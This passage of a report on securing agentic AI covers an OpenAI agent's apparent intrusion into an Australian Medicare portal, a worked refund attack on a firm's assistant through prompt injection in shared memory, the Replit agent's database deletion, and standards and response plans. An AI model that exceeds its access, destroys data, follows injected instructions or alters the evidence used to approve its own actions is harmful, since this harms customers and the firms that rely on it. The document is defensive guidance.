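OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion by 12 August, while reviewing billions of past runs. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September. The company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its email went to a mailbox for security tips from the public, where staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, first saw it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that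 evening. The prime minister's office heard about the intrusion on 19 September.

54 days passed before OpenAI had a record of the intrusion, another 29 before it told the victim, and five more before the portal went offline. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that Services Australia might never have discovered the intrusion without the email. Five days is a long time to leave a known flaw open. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said AI had cut the usual time between discovering a flaw and exploiting it from about two and a half years to about ten hours. Even if his figure is only roughly right, an organisation needs someone to read its security mailbox at weekends.

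Europe's reporting deadlines might not have helped much. The GDPR's deadline would not have applied if the agent saw no personal data. NIS2 requires the victim to report, and only once it knows about the incident. A company whose agent damages someone else's system therefore needs its own rule about when to tell them. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had learned it was better to inform others "even with partial information", and that it now notifies the affected party before it fully understands what happened. The mail-order firm could adopt the same rule with a one-day limit, and telephone the other organisation's security staff as well as sending an email.

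Two inquiries followed, but neither has publicly explained why the government's systems missed the intrusion, although the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had promised an answer, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a "rapid review" by its own agencies but did not release the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The deputy prime minister said the unpublished report shows that Australia has "really good cybersecurity protections", as Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported. Nobody outside the government can check that claim, and it is hard to reconcile with the government's systems missing the intrusion for twelve weeks.

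The review recommends that the government "consider" mandatory incident reporting, although some headlines announced it as mandatory. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that this recommendation creates no duty and sets no start date. The government plans a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to notify it rapidly, but it has not said how long they would have.

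The parliamentary committee running the other inquiry sent early advice to Albanese in a letter on 12 October. It recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It also wants developers to track incidents and report them by clear deadlines, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*. OpenAI supports mandatory reporting. The Australian Federal Police told the committee that it had not opened an investigation into the intrusion because nobody had formally reported a crime.

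## Ownership, standards and measures of progress

Before the invented refund attack, the mail-order firm's developers gave the assistant a shared memory and the power to record returns, and nobody else had to agree to either change. Better logs would not have prevented that. The firm has to decide in advance who may change the assistant, who may refuse a change and who answers for any loss.

### Who decides what

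| Role | What it decides | At the mail-order firm |
|---|---|---|
| Business owner | Whether the assistant is worth its residual risk | Head of customer service |
| Security | Which limits the assistant needs, and whether they work | IT manager, with an outside tester |
| Legal | Which laws apply and what the firm must report | An outside lawyer |
| Engineering | How to enforce the limits in code | Two developers |

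The head of customer service should be the one to accept the residual risk because she benefits from the assistant and can reduce the risk by giving up a feature. She needs a specific statement to sign, for example that one hijack could disclose the sender's own record and pay out up to €500 a day in false refunds until someone notices. If she signs a form that only rates the risk as "medium", she may not know what she has agreed to.

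She can accept a €500 loss because the firm bears it. A leak of customers' addresses harms the customers, and the GDPR requires suitable protection whatever risk she is willing to accept. The lawyer therefore has to tell her which risks she cannot simply accept. If she and the IT manager disagree about a release, the managing director should decide and record the reason.

In a small firm, one person may hold two roles, but nobody should be the only tester of their own work. The IT manager also owns the office software's summary feature, so the outside tester should check that feature.

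With these roles in place, the IT manager could have pointed out that the shared memory would carry one customer's text into other customers' sessions, and asked for a separate memory for each customer. The lawyer would have wanted a deletion date for any saved addresses. The developers would then have had to build both and repeat the release tests.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners recommend that organisations' policies define legal accountability and risk ownership for agents, but they do not say which job should hold which responsibility.

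### AI security as part of ordinary cyber security

The agencies advise against treating AI security as a separate discipline. They reason that AI systems run on ordinary software and networks and face many of the same threats as other IT, so an organisation can apply the access controls, monitoring and incident response it already has. At the mail-order firm, the assistant would go on the same list of systems as the website, and the same person would answer night-time alerts for both.

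The refund attack supports this advice because the firm had to trace it from a payment to a warehouse entry and then to a note in the assistant's memory. A separate AI team with access only to the assistant would have seen only part of that trail.

Existing procedures still need changes. The agencies acknowledge that governance designed for people does not always suit agents, and that security tools for agents have gaps. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026), Ariel Fogel of the security company Pillar Security, who co-led OWASP's work on agent governance, goes further, arguing that agents work at machine speed and need monitoring that can keep up. The firm can keep its existing staff and procedures and add tests and automatic limits for agents.

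Appendix A of the Five Eyes guidance lists what an organisation should have in place before it introduces agents. The table groups its main points.

| Prerequisite | What the mail-order firm should check |
|---|---|
| Strong authentication | Can anyone reach the order database or the payment system with only a password? |
| Least privilege, with temporary credentials | Does each account have only the access its job needs, and does extra access end with the task? |
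| A secure, isolated environment with encryption and rate limits | Could a fault in one system spread to the payment system? |
| Checks on messages between systems | Would the refund software reject an altered message, or an old "goods received" message that someone sent again? |
| Secure development and supply chain management | Does a second person review code, and does the firm know which packages it uses? |
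| Threat modelling | Has anyone written down how an attacker could misuse the system? |
| A tested incident plan | Have staff practised it, including at a weekend? |

Most of these points would apply to a firm with no AI. A firm whose developers all share one permanent database password should fix that before it buys a product to detect prompt injection.

As a prerequisite, the agencies say that a system should include only components that its owner "fully understands". This is hard to meet literally because, as they also warn, complex models can behave in ways their creators did not foresee. The firm can reasonably take the prerequisite to mean understanding what the model can read and do.

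The law firm briefing *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (Mayer Brown, 2026) counts more than 100 recommendations in the guidance. The recommendations have no legal force, though Mayer Brown expects they may influence regulators. A small firm cannot act on all of them at once, so the prerequisites are a sensible place to start.

### The voluntary standards

The most complete free checklist comes from ETSI, a European standards body. Its specification TS 104 223 has 13 principles divided into 72 provisions (ETSI, 2025). The successor, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223; ETSI, 2025), is a full European Standard and separates the duties of developers from those of system operators. The mail-order firm has both sets of duties because it built its assistant and runs it.

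EN 304 223 requires an inventory that includes the connections between systems, security tests before deployment, and logs. It also requires a published policy on how outsiders can report a flaw, though this would have limited value if nobody read the reports at weekends. The text never mentions agents, but one provision covers their main danger by limiting an AI system's permissions on other systems to those it needs to function and requiring a risk assessment of each permission. The provision on threat modelling is weaker. Its examples are poisoned training data and two ways of extracting information about that data. Indirect prompt injection appears only in the introduction, so a firm that worked only from the examples would overlook the risk of malicious instructions in emails to its support mailbox.

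The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is preparing more detailed guidance. Its catalogue SP 800-53 lists security controls for any computer system, and an "overlay" selects and adapts them for one kind of use. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes overlays for assistants, single agents and groups of agents, but includes only one draft, an outline for predictive AI. NIST changed the project's name from *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* in October 2026 because an executive order requires US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

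NIST has said more about agents' identities. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) presents ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026), each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and access that is minimal, temporary and easy to revoke. An agent's permissions should be separate from its decisions about what to try. The mail-order firm's existing permission limits match this. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully satisfy every principle, and it plans demonstrations and a practical guide.

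ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, such as its policies, responsibilities and internal audits. *Enterprise Security in the Agentic AI Era*, an online reference guide, calls it the first certifiable standard for an AI management system. A certificate may show that an organisation reviews its risks regularly, but not whether an attacker could use a hostile email to get a customer's address from its AI assistant.

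ISO/IEC 27090 deals with attacks. According to its catalogue entry (ISO/IEC, 2026), it provides information for organisations of any size that develop or use AI. IsecT's independent summary, *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026), reports that the standard covers at least a dozen threats, including prompt injection, with about a page on each. IsecT criticises the standard for focusing on deliberate outside attacks and leaving out accidents and dishonest employees. That focus would exclude the Replit deletion, in which an agent destroyed a database without any attacker.

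Like NIST's identity principles, OWASP's maturity model deals specifically with agents. It appeared in June 2026 in *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance*, now at version 2.01. The model compares a rating of the AI an organisation uses with a rating of its governance. The first runs from unapproved tools (AT0) and assistants embedded by a vendor (AT1) to agents the organisation built itself (AT5). The second runs from Level 0, where the organisation does not recognise the risks particular to agents, to Level 3, where it monitors agents continuously and has a way to stop them. At Level 2, the organisation has a named owner and requires human approval for high-impact decisions, but checks its agents only periodically. If governance is too weak for the agent, OWASP recommends adding controls or reducing the agent's permissions and autonomy.

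The mail-order firm's support assistant is AT5 and its office summary feature is AT1. The AT5 rating is a crude guide to risk, because it stayed the same when the firm cut the number of records one hijack could reach from 200,000 to one. Saleme, in *The Agentic Maturity Model Is Missing an Axis*, adds that the model does not record who has verified an organisation's claimed level. A firm could therefore claim Level 3 for a stop switch that nobody has tested.

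| Document | Status in December 2026 | Does it cover agents? | Best use for the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Adopted in December 2025 | Only through general rules, such as limits on permissions | A checklist for the whole programme |
| NIST's control overlays | In development | Planned | None yet |
| NIST's identity principles | Published on 27 October 2026; practical guide to follow | Yes | Designing the assistant's accounts and credentials |
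| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published in December 2023 | Only as AI systems in general | Certification, if business customers ask for it |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Published on 14 October 2026 | IsecT's summary does not mention them | Background on types of attack |
| OWASP's maturity model | Published in June 2026 | Yes | Deciding which tools need attention first |

None of these documents creates the legal presumption of conformity that prEN 18282 may eventually give providers of high-risk systems. The mail-order firm does not need that presumption, so it can adopt the useful parts of each and skip certification for now.

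### Measures that show security

A programme can complete every required document and still leave the assistant easy to exploit. The table applies five security measures to the mail-order firm on the morning it discovered the refund attack, and pairs each with a compliance measure on which the firm could have scored perfectly that day.

| Security measure | The firm that morning | Compliance measure |
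|---|---|---|
| Share of assistants and agents with a named owner | 2 of 2, after it removed the browser extension | Share with a transparency notice |
| Agents that fail the Rule of Two without approval | 1 | Human oversight policy signed |
| Worst-case records per hijack | The sender's record, plus everyone's details in the shared memory | Privacy assessment completed |
| Time to revoke credentials | About 30 minutes after the warehouse check | Incident plan approved |
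| Age of the last adaptive test | No valid test since the memory was added | Annual security test completed |

The share of AI tools with an owner is only as reliable as the inventory, because a firm can reach 100% if it doesn't look for unapproved tools. Each month, someone should compare the inventory with network traffic and the apps that can access staff mailboxes.

The support assistant has all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two. The rule allows a reliable automatic check to replace a person's approval, and the warehouse record was such a check for small refunds until the assistant could change it. The firm should therefore recalculate this figure whenever an agent gets a new tool, and count an agent as failing if it can alter the evidence used to approve its actions.

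For the worst case, the firm should count every record an attacker could extract before a limit or a person stops them, including records in memory and in any logs the assistant can read. The firm should assume that the model follows the attacker's instructions, so a more resistant model does not lower the count.

The firm has to run a drill to measure how long it takes to revoke credentials. Timing starts when someone reports a problem and stops when every system refuses the old keys. If an attacker could copy 500 records a minute with a stolen key, a 30-minute delay would expose 15,000 records. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*, an opinion piece, treats the speed of revocation as a central question for agents. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes new US guidance in which cloud providers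 and their customers have to coordinate when they revoke access. Because suppliers affect how long revocation takes, the firm should include them in the drill and run it once outside working hours.

An organisation should count only tests of the present configuration when it measures the age of its last adaptive test. Even if the firm had attacked its assistant thoroughly a week before adding the shared memory, it would have learned nothing about note 17.

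These figures are sensible indicators, but they do not predict how many attacks will succeed. Which figures a firm should track also depends on the AI systems it uses. Amy Chang of Cisco told Help Net Security, in *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments*, that a company just starting to connect language models does not need detailed tracing of agents. The mail-order firm needs it because its assistant pays refunds.

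### What readiness surveys show

Cisco's *State of AI Security 2026*, as summarised by Help Net Security, reports that only 29% of organisations said they were prepared to secure the agents they planned to deploy. Cisco sells security products and benefits if companies feel unprepared. Help Net Security does not give the sample size, so the figure cannot support a precise claim about companies in general.

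The 29% figure also reflects confidence. Some of those organisations may have been wrong about their defences, just as most people in the study by Li and colleagues overestimated their ability to notice an attack. Others outside the 29% may have had good controls but answered cautiously. IBM's figure on policies for detecting unapproved AI has a similar weakness, because an organisation can have a policy without anyone checking. A more useful survey would ask when each organisation last tested its agents by attacking them and how long it took to revoke their access.

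### The first 90 days for a firm that only buys assistants

A small firm with no developers cannot change how its assistants work, but it can control what they reach. This order puts the quickest reductions in risk first:

1. **Days 1–10.** Name an owner for each assistant and a deputy who can switch it off. List every tool in use, including those that staff installed themselves. Ask a lawyer which notices the firm owes, since Article 50 already applies.
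2. **Days 11–25.** Remove tools that nobody needs. Switch off outside links, images and automatic actions where the settings allow it, and turn off email summaries for anyone who pays suppliers.
3. **Days 26–40.** Require a second step at sign-in, close former employees' accounts and restrict shared folders. An assistant that works through an employee's account can then reach less.
4. **Days 41–60.** Send each supplier the questions about tests, logs, changes and incidents, and put the answers into the contract. Disconnect customer records from any assistant whose supplier will not provide logs.
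5. **Days 61–75.** With the supplier's permission, set up a test account with invented records and email it hostile instructions. Revise the wording after each failure. Then time how long it takes to cut the assistant off from email and files.
6. **Days 76–90.** Have each owner write down the worst thing a hijack could still do, and either accept it or reduce the assistant's access. Set a date for the next test, and repeat it sooner if the supplier announces a new model or tool.

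The second and third steps probably provide most of the protection, so the firm should not wait for its suppliers' answers before starting them.

### The first 90 days for a firm that builds agents

The mail-order firm needs a longer list because it is responsible for the code around the model. If its assistant is already live, the firm should also use the first week to limit the damage an attack could do before the rest of the work is finished.

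| Days | Work | Who leads | Finished when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | Assign the four roles, stop adding tools, cap daily refunds and install an outside stop switch | Business owner | Someone has used the switch successfully |
| 8–20 | Complete the inventory, apply the Rule of Two, rank the worst outcomes and check Appendix A; decide which laws apply | Security, with legal | Each serious outcome has an owner and a proposed limit |
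| 21–45 | Give the assistant its own identity and short-lived tokens; check every tool call; restrict outgoing connections; record what the model reads and does | Engineering | A scripted hijack cannot reach another customer's record |
| 46–60 | Replace free tool choice with the fixed refund program; lock package versions and approve connectors | Engineering | No customer's email can add a step to the program |
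| 61–75 | Run adaptive attacks with someone who did not build the assistant; test the employees who approve refunds; practise an incident at a weekend | Security | Every release condition passes, and the firm has a measured time to revoke credentials |
| 76–90 | Accept or refuse the residual risk, then give the assistant 50 of the 1,000 daily messages | Business owner | The five measures are ready for the first monthly review |

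After day 90, the firm can raise the share of messages gradually, as long as the measures do not worsen. New tools and permissions should go through the same four roles and the same tests.

If the work runs late, the firm should drop features and keep the tests. An assistant that fails its refund tests on day 75 could still answer general questions about deliveries and returns without access to customer records or payments. Employees would continue to handle refunds.
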